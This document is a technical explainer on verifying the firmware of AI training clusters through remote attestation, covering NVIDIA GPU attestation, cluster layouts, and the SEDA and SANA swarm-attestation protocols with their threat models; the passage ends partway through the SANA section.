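# Verifying the software of AI training clusters by aggregating attestation reports over a spanning tree

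## Attestation reports, training clusters and spanning trees

Remote attestation lets one computer, the verifier, find out over a network what software another computer has loaded. The other computer answers with an attestation report, a statement of its software signed by a small protected part of its hardware. Malware elsewhere on the device cannot produce that signature. Engineers first worked out the procedure for one device at a time, and researchers later extended it to swarms, which are groups of small networked devices such as sensors and household appliances. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes the goal of swarm attestation as checking the whole group more efficiently than checking each device separately. Some swarm protocols arrange the devices in a tree, and the ones in the middle combine what they receive from the devices below them.

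A cluster for training AI models is also a large group of networked devices, and several parties have reason to check what software it runs. The company that operates it and the customers who rent it want to know that nobody has secretly installed altered firmware on a few of its machines. A government inspector may want to confirm what the company has declared. The tree method may not carry over from sensors to accelerators, the chips that do the training computations, because it relies on assumptions about the devices in the middle of the tree that a cluster may not satisfy.

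### One attestation from start to finish

Attestation usually works by challenge and response. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, called the nonce. The device's root of trust, the protected part that holds the signing key, takes measurements of the software and signs them together with the nonce. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that comes out different if even one bit of the software changes. The verifier then compares each measurement with its reference value, the hash that approved software produces.

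Without the nonce, an attacker could ask a healthy device for a report, infect the device, and answer every later request with the old report. A nonce prevents this replay, but it doesn't protect against malware that arrives just after a genuine measurement. Banks and colleagues therefore slightly overstate its protection when they describe nonces as the common countermeasure to "time-of-check to time-of-use" attacks, in which a device runs something other than what the verifier checked.

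NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs follow this pattern with more steps. NVIDIA publishes little about the internals, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the procedure on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. The GPU signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at start-up from the fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. If that firmware changes, so does the attestation key. The GPU uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. Gu and colleagues conclude from NVIDIA's patents that a small security processor called SEC2 does the signing, while an NVIDIA talk credited a different processor. Both are inside the protected part of the chip, so the difference doesn't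 matter to a verifier.

An attestation of one GPU then runs as follows:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, in which each certificate's signature leads back to the one above. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver on the host machine supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. Since an attacker may control the driver, the verifier throws away the root certificate it received and puts in its own copy. It checks the signatures up to the root and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate on the way.
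2. The verifier sends its nonce and requests a report.
3. The GPU returns 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a block of data that identifies the versions of its driver and its VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. It signs the report with the attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the attestation certificate. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the company's list of the results that its verifiers return, has a separate true-or-false entry for each of these checks.
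5. Using the version numbers, the verifier fetches two files of reference values, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks the signatures and certificates of the files themselves, then compares the measurements with the values they allow. A single mismatch fails the GPU.

The driver appears in a report about the GPU partly because NVIDIA ships some of the GPU's firmware inside driver releases. NVIDIA runs the service that distributes the reference files, the certificate service, and a remote verifier for customers who prefer not to check reports themselves. A pass therefore means that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU and that its firmware matches what NVIDIA has published, though that firmware may still have flaws.

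Anyone who has the certificates can check an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report, but only the GPU can make it. This matters a great deal once other machines handle the reports. According to Banks and colleagues, protocols for small devices commonly assume that the device and verifier share a secret key from the factory, because public-key cryptography is too demanding for many such devices. Anyone who can check a report with a shared key can also forge one.

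The report does not identify the training program. NVIDIA's list has entries for the driver version, the VBIOS version, secure boot and the state of the debugging facilities, but none for the job the GPU is running. Two GPUs with the same firmware would give matching measurements even if one were idle and the other were training a model that its owner had promised not to train. For NVIDIA's newest racks, *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026) says that customers can check "the running workload", along with firmware and drivers, against reference values that NVIDIA supplies. NVIDIA can supply such values for its own software, but it has no approved copy of a laboratory's private training code. Proving which program ran is therefore a separate problem, which matters most to an outside inspector.

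### How a training cluster is laid out

In NVIDIA's GB200 generation, technicians install and remove flat servers called compute trays. In NVIDIA's own configuration, each tray holds two CPUs and four GPUs. NVIDIA's *data center architecture* puts 18 compute trays in a rack, for a total of 72 GPUs, along with nine switch trays that connect them. The links inside the rack, called NVLink, are fast enough for software to treat all 72 GPUs as one large accelerator. An Ethernet or InfiniBand network connects the racks. NVLink and the network between racks make up the accelerator fabric, which carries training traffic.

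Each tray also has a management controller, a small separate computer that can switch the tray on and off, read its sensors and update its firmware. It works even while the tray's main processors are down. The nine switch trays have controllers too, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, so one rack contains at least 27. The controllers do not communicate over the accelerator fabric. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* describes a management network that connects the controllers of compute and switch trays and keeps their traffic separate from other traffic.

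A management controller is an obvious candidate for a collector, an interior node that only gathers reports from other devices. It sits beside the GPUs and can reach the outside without disturbing a training run. But it runs its own software, which an attacker can subvert, and NVIDIA's security design treats it as untrusted. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, the management controller is one of the routes by which an attacker may reach a GPU's configuration.

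Meta has published figures for two large installations. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five buildings with 150 megawatts of power. Meta departed from NVIDIA's layout by putting 36 GPUs in each rack, joining pairs of racks with trunk cables into groups of 72, and putting two GPUs in each server instead of four. That works out to about 2,300 racks of GPUs and more than 41,000 servers. A back-end network with three levels of switches gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second for training, and an ordinary front-end network gives it another 200.

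The other installation, Meta's Prometheus supercluster in New Albany, Ohio, is larger. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, with roughly one million planned. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres from satellite images and public filings, estimates that its current computing power equals that of about 536,000 H100s. A verifier needs the number of devices, which this estimate doesn't give.

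Saving bandwidth is the weaker reason to use a tree in a training cluster. Each GPU's 64 hashes, at 32 to 64 bytes each, come to between two and four kilobytes, so the measurements of all 83,000 GPUs in the Ardestani cluster would fill about a third of a gigabyte at most. The front-end connection of a single GPU could carry that in under a fiftieth of a second. Even with the certificates added, a training cluster does not have to ration its transmissions as battery-powered sensors do. The stronger reason to share out the task is the work of checking 83,000 signatures and as many sets of certificates, and of making the accompanying requests to NVIDIA's services.

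Faults are a second practical problem. Lee and colleagues report that Meta's recent training runs averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, which has since improved to more than 54,000. At the better rate, a run on 54,000 GPUs stops about once an hour. Some of these interruptions leave devices unable to answer a verifier, though many do not. Banks and colleagues observe that most attestation protocols assume that a device that fails to respond is compromised. In a cluster of Meta's size, a verifier that followed this rule would probably raise regular alarms over broken hardware, and an attacker could blame a hardware fault for a machine that was missing from the count for an hour.

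### Spanning trees

A spanning tree of a network is a set of its links that connects every node without forming a loop. If the network has *n* nodes, the tree has exactly *n* − 1 links, and only one path along the tree joins any two nodes. If one node is chosen as the root, every other node has a single parent, its neighbour on the path to the root.

Suppose a network has seven devices, A to G. Cables connect A to B and C, B to D and E, and C to F and G. Two more cables connect B to C and E to F. The first six cables form a spanning tree because they connect every device without a loop. The verifier communicates only with A instead of with all seven devices. Its nonce travels from A to B and C, and from there to D, E, F and G, and the answers return along the same paths. A, B and C are interior nodes, since each receives reports from below and sends data up. D, E, F and G are leaves. No device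 handles reports from more than two children.

Such trees stay shallow as they grow. With two children per node, 17 levels hold 131,071 devices, more than enough for the 83,000 GPUs. With 36 children per node, five levels are enough.

The physical layout of a training cluster largely determines its tree. GPUs sit under the management controller of their tray, trays under a collector for the rack, and racks under a collector for the hall, with the verifier at the top. The one difference from the swarm example is that every GPU is a leaf and the interior nodes are other machines, whereas A, B and C are themselves devices under examination, of the same kind as the rest. Even a flawless set of GPU reports therefore contains no information about the software of the collectors that delivered them, unless the collectors have roots of trust and attest too.

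### What an interior node can do with reports

Suppose D has loaded altered firmware and the other six devices are healthy. All information about D reaches the verifier through B and then A. How much damage A or B could do depends on what the protocol requires of interior nodes.

In verdict aggregation, interior nodes check their children and send up only the results. B compares the reports of D and E with the reference values and tells A that one passed. C tells A that both of its children passed. A has checked B and C itself, and both passed, so it announces five passes out of six, and the verifier needs to check only A. The size of the messages and the verifier's work hardly grow with the size of the tree. But B did not pass on D's signature, so if B had claimed that both of its children passed, neither A nor the verifier would have had any evidence to contradict it.

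With signature aggregation, the verifier still does the checking but has less to check. Certain signature schemes allow anyone to merge many signatures into one short signature without knowing any secret key. B merges the signatures of D and E with its own, and adds a note that D's measurement differs from the expected one. A does the same with what it gets from B and C. The verifier checks the single merged signature against the public keys and statements of all seven devices. B cannot turn D's bad measurement into a good one, because D never signed a good one, but it can leave D out. The verifier will notice the omission only if it has an inventory, its own list of the devices that should report and their public keys. Every device must also sign with a scheme that permits merging.

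Relaying requires the least work from an interior node, which forwards each signed report unchanged. Three reports travel from B to A, and seven reach the verifier. The verifier checks all seven, as it would without a tree, but the tree reduces the number of connections. B cannot edit D's report without breaking the signature. It can still delay or lose the report, and the verifier can again use an inventory to detect that it is missing.

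As the example shows, verdict aggregation saves the verifier the most work, but the verifier must assume that the machines doing that work are honest. NVIDIA's use of public-key signatures does not remove the need for this assumption. B can check a GPU's report without being able to forge one, but if B sends up only a count, it can report a false count without forging anything.

### Three attackers

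Whether attestation over a spanning tree can verify a training cluster depends on who is trying to deceive the verifier. Banks and colleagues distinguish five types of adversary, ranging from one who spreads malware remotely to one who captures a device and rebuilds its hardware, and they note that attestation protocols typically ignore the physical ones. For a cluster, it is enough to consider three attackers of increasing strength.

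The software-only attacker can change a device's ordinary software but cannot reach its root of trust or its keys. The standard example is malware that spreads through a company's servers. Attestation is designed to catch this attacker at a leaf such as D, where the root of trust measures the altered firmware and signs a hash that reveals the change. At an interior node such as B, the malware cannot alter the count of B's children if the code that checks and counts them runs inside B's protected part, but it can make B report anything about D and E if that code is an ordinary program on a management controller.

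The key-extracting attacker has obtained a device's signing or authentication keys, for instance by opening the chip. With D's key it can sign any measurement under any nonce, and cryptography alone cannot reveal the fraud, however the tree is arranged. Schemes differ in how much the attacker can falsify with one device's keys. Under relaying, B's key lets the attacker forge a report about B. Under verdict aggregation, B's keys also authenticate its results for every device below it, so the attacker can forge verdicts on the whole branch.

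An attacker with physical access to a GPU can't necessarily extract its keys. The threat model in Gu and colleagues includes an attacker at the host machine who rewrites the GPU's firmware, eavesdrops on the wires between CPU and GPU, or removes the card. It excludes one who strips the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside, because this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That exclusion is reasonable for a thief with one GPU and little time, but less so for an organisation that owns a hundred thousand GPUs and can sacrifice some.

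The strongest attacker is the cluster's own operator. It controls the buildings, the staff, both networks and every management controller, and it probably wrote the records a verifier would use to compile an inventory. Many of its possible attacks require no stolen key. It could leave a row of racks off the inventory, or answer for one server with a GPU from another, unless something ties the reports of a server's CPUs to those of its GPUs. NVIDIA's design treats the owner of the host machine as a possible attacker, but it is meant to protect a customer who chooses the software and wants it to run unaltered. When an inspector examines a laboratory that trains on its own cluster, the laboratory is both the customer and the owner, and it owns every interior node in the tree.

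## SEDA: each device checks its children and reports a count

SEDA, short for Scalable Embedded Device Attestation, is the original example of verdict aggregation. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) presented it as the first attestation scheme for swarms, and *ESAU* (2026), a proposal for attesting internet-connected devices, still describes it that way. The verifier receives a single signed message with two numbers: how many devices passed and how many the swarm checked. It doesn't need to know what device models the swarm contains, what software they run or how they are connected. Asokan and colleagues wanted this partly for secrecy. A factory may hire an outside maintenance firm that has to confirm the machines are sound without learning how the factory is set up.

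The devices do the rest themselves. In SEDA's model, the software-only attacker can also read, alter or delete any message on the network. Asokan and colleagues leave out attacks that only disrupt the service, because they expect the attacker to want to stay unnoticed.

### Joining the swarm

Before deployment, the swarm's operator gives each device its software, a pair of signing keys and two certificates. The identity certificate confirms that the public key belongs to the device. The code certificate confirms that a particular hash is that of valid software for the device. Each device also gets the operator's public key so it can check other devices' certificates.

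When device D joins next to device B, the two exchange certificates. B checks the operator's signature on D's code certificate and refuses D as a neighbour if the signature is wrong. Otherwise, B stores the hash in the certificate as its reference value for D, and the two devices agree on a secret key that no other device has. D repeats this with each of its neighbours, and again whenever it changes position.

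The reference values are therefore spread over the swarm, and every software update has to reach the neighbours too. In the procedure Asokan and colleagues give, the updated device sends its new code certificate to all its neighbours, which replace the old hash after checking the operator's signature. If an attacker later reinstalls the old version, the device fails the next round. Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Remote Attestation at the Internet of Things Scale*, a survey of swarm protocols, nevertheless object that it is unclear how SEDA handles updates. They also object that each device must keep the same neighbours, which matters for drones but hardly for a training cluster, where the cables stay in place.

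### An attestation round

The seven-device network from the previous section will serve as an example, with an eighth device, H, connected to G. A round has six steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to a device of its choice, here A, which becomes the root of the tree. A generates a session identifier *q*, a random number that marks this round, and sends it to its neighbours B and C with fresh nonces of its own.
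2. A device that receives *q* for the first time takes the sender as its parent, records *q* and contacts its remaining neighbours in the same way. The spanning tree thus forms during the round. If B contacts C over the cable between them after C has already recorded *q*, C declines, and B leaves it out of its count.
3. Each device waits for its children's replies and adds up two totals, both of which start at zero. The number of passes is β and the number of devices checked is τ. For every child, the device adds *b* + β(child) to β and 1 + τ(child) to τ, where *b* is 1 if the child itself passed and 0 if it did not.
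4. The device measures its own software, which gives the hash *c*′. It then computes two message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag calculated from a message and a secret key, and one needs the same key to check it. With *k* for the key shared with the parent, *N* for the parent's nonce and ‖ for joining values end to end, the two codes are:
   - *h*₀ = MAC(*k*; *N* ‖ *q* ‖ β ‖ τ), which protects the totals for the devices below
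   - *h*₁ = MAC(*k*; *N* ‖ *q* ‖ *c*′), which covers the device's own software
5. The device sends β, τ, *h*₀ and *h*₁ to its parent. The parent recomputes *h*₀ from the totals it received and *h*₁ from the hash it stored when the device joined. If *h*₁ matches, the child passes.
6. The root signs the verifier's nonce, the final β and τ, and the hash of its own software. It sends the signature to the verifier along with its two certificates, and then tells the swarm to delete *q*.

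The child never sends its hash, so its parent can determine only whether the software was the expected one. The parent can't report to the verifier what an altered device was running. It also can't prove its verdict to anyone else. B shares a key with D, so B could have made D's codes itself, and A can't check them because it doesn't have that key.

A device that doesn't answer in time gets *b* = 0, β = 0 and τ = −1. The −1 cancels the 1 that the parent adds for each child, so the unresponsive device isn't counted in the total. The same rule keeps a device with several neighbours from being counted twice.

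### The verifier's test

The verifier knows the number of devices in the swarm, *s*. It accepts if the root's signature is valid for approved software and

β = τ = *s* − 1.

The 1 stands for the root, which the totals leave out because the signature covers its software. In the example, *s* is 8, so both totals must be 7.

Suppose D has altered firmware. It has no children, so it reports zero for both totals. Its *h*₁ does not match the hash that B stored, so B counts one pass, from E, out of two devices. G reports one pass out of one for H, and C reports three out of three for F, G and H. A adds B's own pass to B's total, making two out of three, and C's own pass to C's total, making four out of four. A then signs β = 6 and τ = 7, and the verifier rejects the swarm.

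| State of D | B sends (β, τ) | C sends (β, τ) | A signs (β, τ) | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 7, 7 | accepts |
| Altered | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | 6, 7 | rejects |
| Silent | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | rejects |

An altered device makes β smaller than τ. A device that doesn't respond lowers both equally, so β still equals τ. The verifier notices the absence only because it knows there should be seven devices, and it doesn't learn that the missing one is D. Because *s* is only a count, it can't show whether the devices that answered are the right ones.

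The test also tolerates no failures. Asokan and colleagues argue that a verifier can treat compromised and unreachable devices alike, because neither is working properly. In a large cluster, where hardware faults are routine, a single broken server would make the whole cluster fail the test.

In one extension of SEDA, each parent adds the identifiers of failed children to its message, so the verifier receives a list of the devices that failed. This makes the messages longer, and Asokan and colleagues recommend it for small swarms or swarms where few failures are expected. The longer messages would not be a problem in a cluster with bandwidth to spare. Other extensions give important devices more weight in the totals, let devices move during a round, or check only a random sample.

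### Prototypes and run times

Asokan and colleagues implemented SEDA on two research designs for small processors, neither of which was available as a manufactured chip. In SMART, the attestation code sits in read-only memory, and a memory protection unit releases the keys only while the processor is running that code. For SEDA, they added the code for joining, checking and counting to the read-only memory, and a small area of protected, rewritable memory for the neighbours' keys and the session identifiers. TrustLite, which comes from an Intel research platform, isolates several such programs from the rest of the system with programmable access rules and checks their integrity at start-up.

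| | SMART (8 MHz) | TrustLite (24 MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| Making or checking a MAC | 48 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Making a signature | 56.9 s | 0.35 s |

On both designs, a signature takes more than a thousand times as long as a MAC (the SMART signature time is estimated from its MAC time), so only the root signs. Every other device computes two MACs and checks at most two for each child. This takes a SMART device with three neighbours about 0.6 seconds, including generating nonces. The keys and certificates of a device with 12 neighbours fit in half of a low-cost controller's 1,024 bytes of flash memory.

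The SEDA paper used a network simulator for larger swarms, replacing the cryptography with delays of the right length and setting the delay of each wireless link to 20 milliseconds. The simulated swarms ranged from 10 to 1,000,000 devices. In trees, the run time grew with the logarithm of the number of devices, because all devices at the same depth work at the same time. It grew linearly in chains, where each device waits for the next, and in stars, where one device checks all the others. When the simulated verifier attested each device individually, the time grew linearly even in trees. This comparison understates SEDA's advantage because it leaves out the verifier's own checking, which is constant in SEDA but grows with the swarm in the individual method.

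A binary tree with 20 levels holds about a million devices. According to the formula in the paper, the MACs and nonces for such a tree take about 10 seconds on SMART, and the root's signature adds another 57 seconds. A longer technical report, *SEDA Scalable Embedded Device Attestation*, plots run times for a million devices on a chart that ends at 25 seconds, so the chart seems to leave out the signature. Either way, run time grows logarithmically with the size of the swarm, because SEDA needs only one signature for the whole swarm.

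Much of this saving has no value in a training cluster. SEDA avoids signatures because a sensor might need a minute to make one, but NVIDIA's GPUs sign their reports anyway, and a server processor can check a signature in a small fraction of a second. SEDA would still reduce the number of signatures the verifier has to check from 83,000 to one.

### What the security proof relies on

Asokan and colleagues call a swarm protocol secure if an attacker who has changed the software of at least one device has only a negligible chance of making the verifier accept. "Negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the keys and nonces get longer. According to their theorem, SEDA is secure in this sense if the attacker cannot forge a signature or a MAC for a given message.

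The proof sketch has two cases. If the attacker has altered the root, the protected code there measures the altered software and signs its hash, so the attacker would have to forge a signature on the approved hash. If the attacker has altered another device, such as D, the *h*₁ that D's protected code computes will not match what B expects. The attacker can then try to forge *h*₁, which the theorem assumes is impossible, or try to hide the failure elsewhere in the tree. It might try to raise β or lower τ, but *h*₀ protects the totals in transit, and the attacker cannot alter the code that computes them. It might also try to make a healthy device answer twice, but a device that has recorded *q* takes part only once.

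So the theorem requires the root of trust in every device to do more than measure and sign. It must also keep the code that checks children and adds up their results out of the attacker's reach. Malware on B then cannot hide the alteration of D, because B's protected code still counts correctly. The same code also reveals the malware on B to A. The malware can stop B from answering, but then the totals are lower than expected.

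The theorem also assumes that the operator is honest. The operator signs the code certificates and issues the identities, so a dishonest operator could certify malicious software and every device would accept it. If a laboratory operates the cluster being inspected, the theorem therefore doesn't protect the inspector against the laboratory.

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 swarm protocols and finds that most support their security claims with proof sketches or informal arguments, as SEDA does. It also notes that SEDA doesn't measure all devices at the same moment. Malware could therefore move between devices, erasing itself from each one before that device is measured, and the verifier would accept a swarm that was never entirely healthy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attacker in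 SEDA's model doesn't restore the original software. The attack is still a realistic worry for a cluster whose servers share a fast network.

### Forging results with one device's keys

Asokan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who extracts all of a device's keys can forge the result for that device and every device below it.

In the example, suppose the attacker has extracted B's keys. Using only the key that B shares with A, it can compute an *h*₁ for B's approved software and an *h*₀ for the totals β = 2 and τ = 2, and A will accept both. D and E may be running any software, or B may not have contacted them at all. No one above B has any evidence about them, because D and E make their codes only for B. If the attacker has A's signing key, it can forge the result for the entire swarm. It can also put the stolen keys into cloned devices elsewhere in the network.

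Asokan and colleagues sketch one remedy, double verification, in which both the parent and the grandparent check each device. When D joins, it agrees on a key with its grandparent A as well as its parent B. In each round, D authenticates its totals and software hash once for each of them. An attacker with B's keys cannot produce the authentication code that A expects from D, so the attacker can no longer invent a result for D.

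The scheme works as long as the attacker has not compromised two neighbouring devices. An attacker with the keys of both B and D controls both of the devices that check D's children and can forge everything further down. Asokan and colleagues give no proof for this extension. The root needs separate treatment because the verifier is not a member of the swarm and shares no keys with B or C, so an attacker with A's signing key could still forge the final message. In a swarm, the verifier can make this harder by choosing a different root at random each time, but the layout of a cluster leaves it less choice.

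Double verification also adds work. A node with *m* children, each with *m* children of its own, must check *m* + *m*² devices, which is 6 in a binary tree and 1,332 with 36 children per node. Interior nodes must also pass their children's codes up one level unchanged, which loses part of the saving from aggregating verdicts.

The condition about neighbours is more plausible for devices scattered over a field, which are hard to capture in pairs, than for servers in a cluster. A server and the collector above it may sit in the same rack, run firmware from the same supplier and have the same administrators, so someone who can compromise one can probably compromise the other.

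Asokan and colleagues also consider detecting the physical attack itself, a remedy best suited to SEDA. They assume that extracting keys takes a device out of service for some minimum time. If neighbours check on each other more often than that, they will notice the absence and can exclude the device from then on. In the technical report's simulations of up to 200,000 devices, the run time of this method grows linearly because the lists of devices grow with the swarm. Ambrosin and colleagues describe two later protocols based on the same idea. In DARPA, devices exchange regular signed messages and log who was present. In SCAPI, a leading device issues a new session key for each period, and a device that was absent cannot obtain it. All of these methods would have trouble in a cluster, where servers constantly go offline for repairs. An operator could extract a key during scheduled maintenance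 to explain the server's absence.

A third protocol in the survey, ESDRA, has three neighbours check each device, with a further check by the head of a local group. This reduces dependence on any single parent but again assumes that a device's neighbours can check it.

### Who would do the checking in a cluster

For SEDA to work among accelerators as it does among sensors, each GPU serving as an interior node would have to check other GPUs inside its own protected part. In the documented design, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, the GPU only answers requests, using a standard protocol called SPDM. NVIDIA's driver on the host machine sends the requests, and a verifier on the host checks the report. Gu and colleagues describe no code in the GPU that requests or checks reports from another device.

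Such code might exist without outsiders knowing, since NVIDIA documents little of what the GPU's security processors do. NVIDIA could presumably also add it, because the security processors are small programmable controllers and parts of their firmware arrive with driver updates. But the GPU runs only firmware with a trusted signature, so a cluster's operator cannot install checking code there, and NVIDIA would have to write it.

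Until then, another machine in the tray does the job, either the host processor or the management controller. If an ordinary program on that machine does the checking, SEDA's proof fails at the step that rules out false totals. Even the software-only attacker could then raise β directly and have the machine authenticate the result with its genuine key.

A better place for the checking code on the host processor is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the host cannot read or change. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run one, and the verifier that Gu and colleagues studied runs inside one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks such a system on Intel hardware by examining the CPU's signed report about the virtual machine together with the GPU's own report. The remote party could instead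 use the CPU's report to confirm that the virtual machine contains an approved checking program, and then accept that program's result for the GPUs.

*Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in general terms. The draft, submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, classifies systems in which a lead device represents several components, and it mentions GPUs as typical components. In the class closest to SEDA, the lead device checks the components' reports and passes on the results. It can also have its own checking program measured and include that measurement in its report. The draft concludes that the remote verifier can then "fully trust" the checking, which is too strong because a measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. The draft is also early, with no formal standing and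 a blank section on security.

A confidential virtual machine is in one respect a weaker foundation than SMART's read-only memory, because the CPU measures the software only when the virtual machine starts. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in that software can change the checking program without changing the measurement. Gu and colleagues also cite recently discovered vulnerabilities in both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, and note that a compromised virtual machine undermines the protection of the GPU attached to it. A GB200 tray uses NVIDIA's Grace CPUs, so an operator would need an equivalent of AMD's or Intel's technology for them.

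The saving at this level would also be small. If every host in Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster checked its own two GPUs, the verifier would still have more than 41,000 CPU reports to check. Reducing that number much further would require some hosts to check others, with protected code at each level of the tree. NVIDIA has not treated this as solved even for a single rack. The programme of the June CC Summit (2026) lists an NVIDIA talk on attestation for its Vera Rubin racks, and the summary calls it a "challenge" to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system.

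## SANA: combining signatures so that interior nodes need no trust

In SEDA, the verifier relies on each parent to report correctly on the whole branch below it. SANA (Secure and Scalable Aggregate Network Attestation; Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) removes this dependence by aggregating signatures. Only the devices being checked need a root of trust, so the interior nodes can be ordinary routers or cloud servers. Even an attacker who rewrites the interior nodes' software or physically extracts their keys cannot make the verifier accept altered software on a device whose hardware is intact.

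This division of roles suits a training cluster better than SEDA's does, because the cluster's GPUs are all leaves and its interior nodes are less trustworthy machines.

### Signatures that multiply

SANA's signatures use groups, which are sets of elements that one can multiply together to get another element of the same set. In these groups it is easy to raise an element to a power, but working backwards to find the power is supposed to be infeasible. A pairing is a function *e* that takes one element from each of two such groups and gives an element of a third. Its useful property is that exponents move to the outside:

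e(aˣ, bʸ) = e(a, b)ˣʸ

A pairing therefore lets anyone confirm that the same secret exponent went into two different elements without learning the exponent. The signature scheme works as follows:

- **Key generation.** A device picks a random secret number x and publishes P = gˣ, where g is a fixed element that everyone knows.
- **Signing.** The device hashes the message m to a group element H(m) and raises it to its secret power, which gives the signature σ = H(m)ˣ.
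- **Checking.** The verifier accepts if e(σ, g) = e(H(m), P). For a genuine signature, both sides equal e(H(m), g)ˣ.
- **Combining.** Anyone can multiply signatures together, since this requires no secret.

Suppose two devices with secrets x and y sign the same message M. The product of their signatures is H(M)ˣ · H(M)ʸ = H(M)ˣ⁺ʸ, and the product of their public keys is gˣ⁺ʸ. The combined signature therefore passes the ordinary check under the combined key, as if one device with the secret x + y had made it. The same holds for 10,000 devices, and the combined signature is still one 32-byte group element.

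An earlier poster by the same group, *Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016), used only this property. It required every device to run identical software, and in simulation it attested 50,000 devices in about 5.3 seconds. SANA also allows different messages, each of which requires one more pairing. The SANA paper calls the result an optimistic aggregate signature, because it is efficient only if most devices sign the same default message.

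### An attestation round

1. The network's owner gives the verifier a signed token with the hashes of all approved software, an expiry time and a counter value that prevents reuse. The owner also supplies K, the product of all the devices' public keys.
2. The verifier sends the token and a fresh nonce to an interior node of its choice. The request spreads and forms a spanning tree, as in SEDA.
3. Each device checks the owner's signature and the counter, so that strangers can't keep the network busy with requests. Its root of trust then measures its software.
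4. If the resulting hash is on the approved list, the device signs the default message M, which consists of a hash of the whole list, the nonce and the counter. If not, the device signs its own software hash with the same nonce and counter, and attaches that hash and its public key.
5. Interior nodes multiply the signatures they receive and merge the attached hashes and keys.
6. The verifier works out K₀, the combined key of the devices that should have signed M. To do this, it divides K by the keys of any absent devices and of those that reported other software. If m₁ to mᵣ are the other messages and K₁ to Kᵣ are the combined keys of their signers, the verifier accepts the signature as genuine if

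e(σ, g) = e(H(M), K₀) · e(H(m₁), K₁) · … · e(H(mᵣ), Kᵣ)

When every device is up to date, only the first term on the right remains. Otherwise, the verifier learns which devices deviated and what each was running, whereas basic SEDA gives it only a count. Anyone who has K can repeat the check, so an operator and an inspector could both examine the same short message.

Devices sign a hash of the list of approved software versions, so devices of different models running different software can still sign the same message. But each device's own protected code must then check whether the device's software is on the list, which is ordinarily the verifier's job. The verifier can't tell from a pass which approved version the device was running, so if someone later finds a flaw in one version, the verifier can't search old results for the devices that had it.

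A cluster could avoid this by having every GPU sign its own measurements and treating the most common set as the default. GPUs with the same software would still sign the same message. Based on the paper's timings, checking 10,000 GPUs split evenly among five configurations would take under three seconds.

### Ten thousand devices, three of them outdated

Ambrosin and colleagues timed the verifier's operations on a small Amazon cloud server. Their formula allows 8.16 milliseconds for each distinct message and 0.33 milliseconds for each multiplication of public keys. If 9,997 of 10,000 devices are up to date and the other three run old software, the final message contains a 32-byte signature, a 32-byte public key for each of the three devices and a 20-byte hash for each old version they run.

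| | Same old version on all three | Three different old versions |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct messages, including M | 2 | 4 |
| Verifier's time by the formula | 17 ms | 33 ms |
| Size of the final message | 148 bytes | 188 bytes |

The formula seems to underestimate the verification time slightly. By the paper's measurements, a pairing takes 7.67 milliseconds and hashing a message to a group element takes 3.39, so the formula's 8.16 milliseconds doesn't cover both. The formula also leaves out the pairing on the left of the equation. Counting every operation for the three devices with the same old version gives about 31 milliseconds. Checking 10,000 such signatures one at a time would take more than two and a half minutes.

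Combining the 10,000 public keys takes another 3.3 seconds, but only once. When a device joins or leaves, a single multiplication or division updates K.

The final message grows as more devices deviate. If an update has missed half the network, the message lists 5,000 keys and takes up 160 kilobytes. For verifiers as weak as a smartphone, Ambrosin and colleagues suggest that interior nodes drop further bad signatures once the number of bad devices reaches a limit. A cluster's verifier does not need this limit, since its networks can easily carry 160 kilobytes.

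The paper's headline result is a simulated attestation of 1,000,000 devices in 2.5 seconds. The simulation probably used faster interior nodes, a mix of Raspberry Pis, Intel Galileo boards and cloud servers. On TyTAN, the research design used to represent small devices, one signature takes 2.2 seconds, and combining signatures up a binary tree of a million such devices would add more than three seconds, for a total of over five. SEDA was faster than SANA when every device was small, but with the faster interior nodes its lead shrank to as little as 1.5 seconds.

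### What a dishonest interior node can still do

In the seven-device tree, B handles the signatures of D and E. Suppose again that D has altered firmware. D's root of trust signs the hash of that firmware. To make the verifier count D among the devices that signed M, B would need H(M) raised to the power of D's secret key, which only D can compute. If B deletes D's signature without reporting it, D's key is still part of K and the equation fails.

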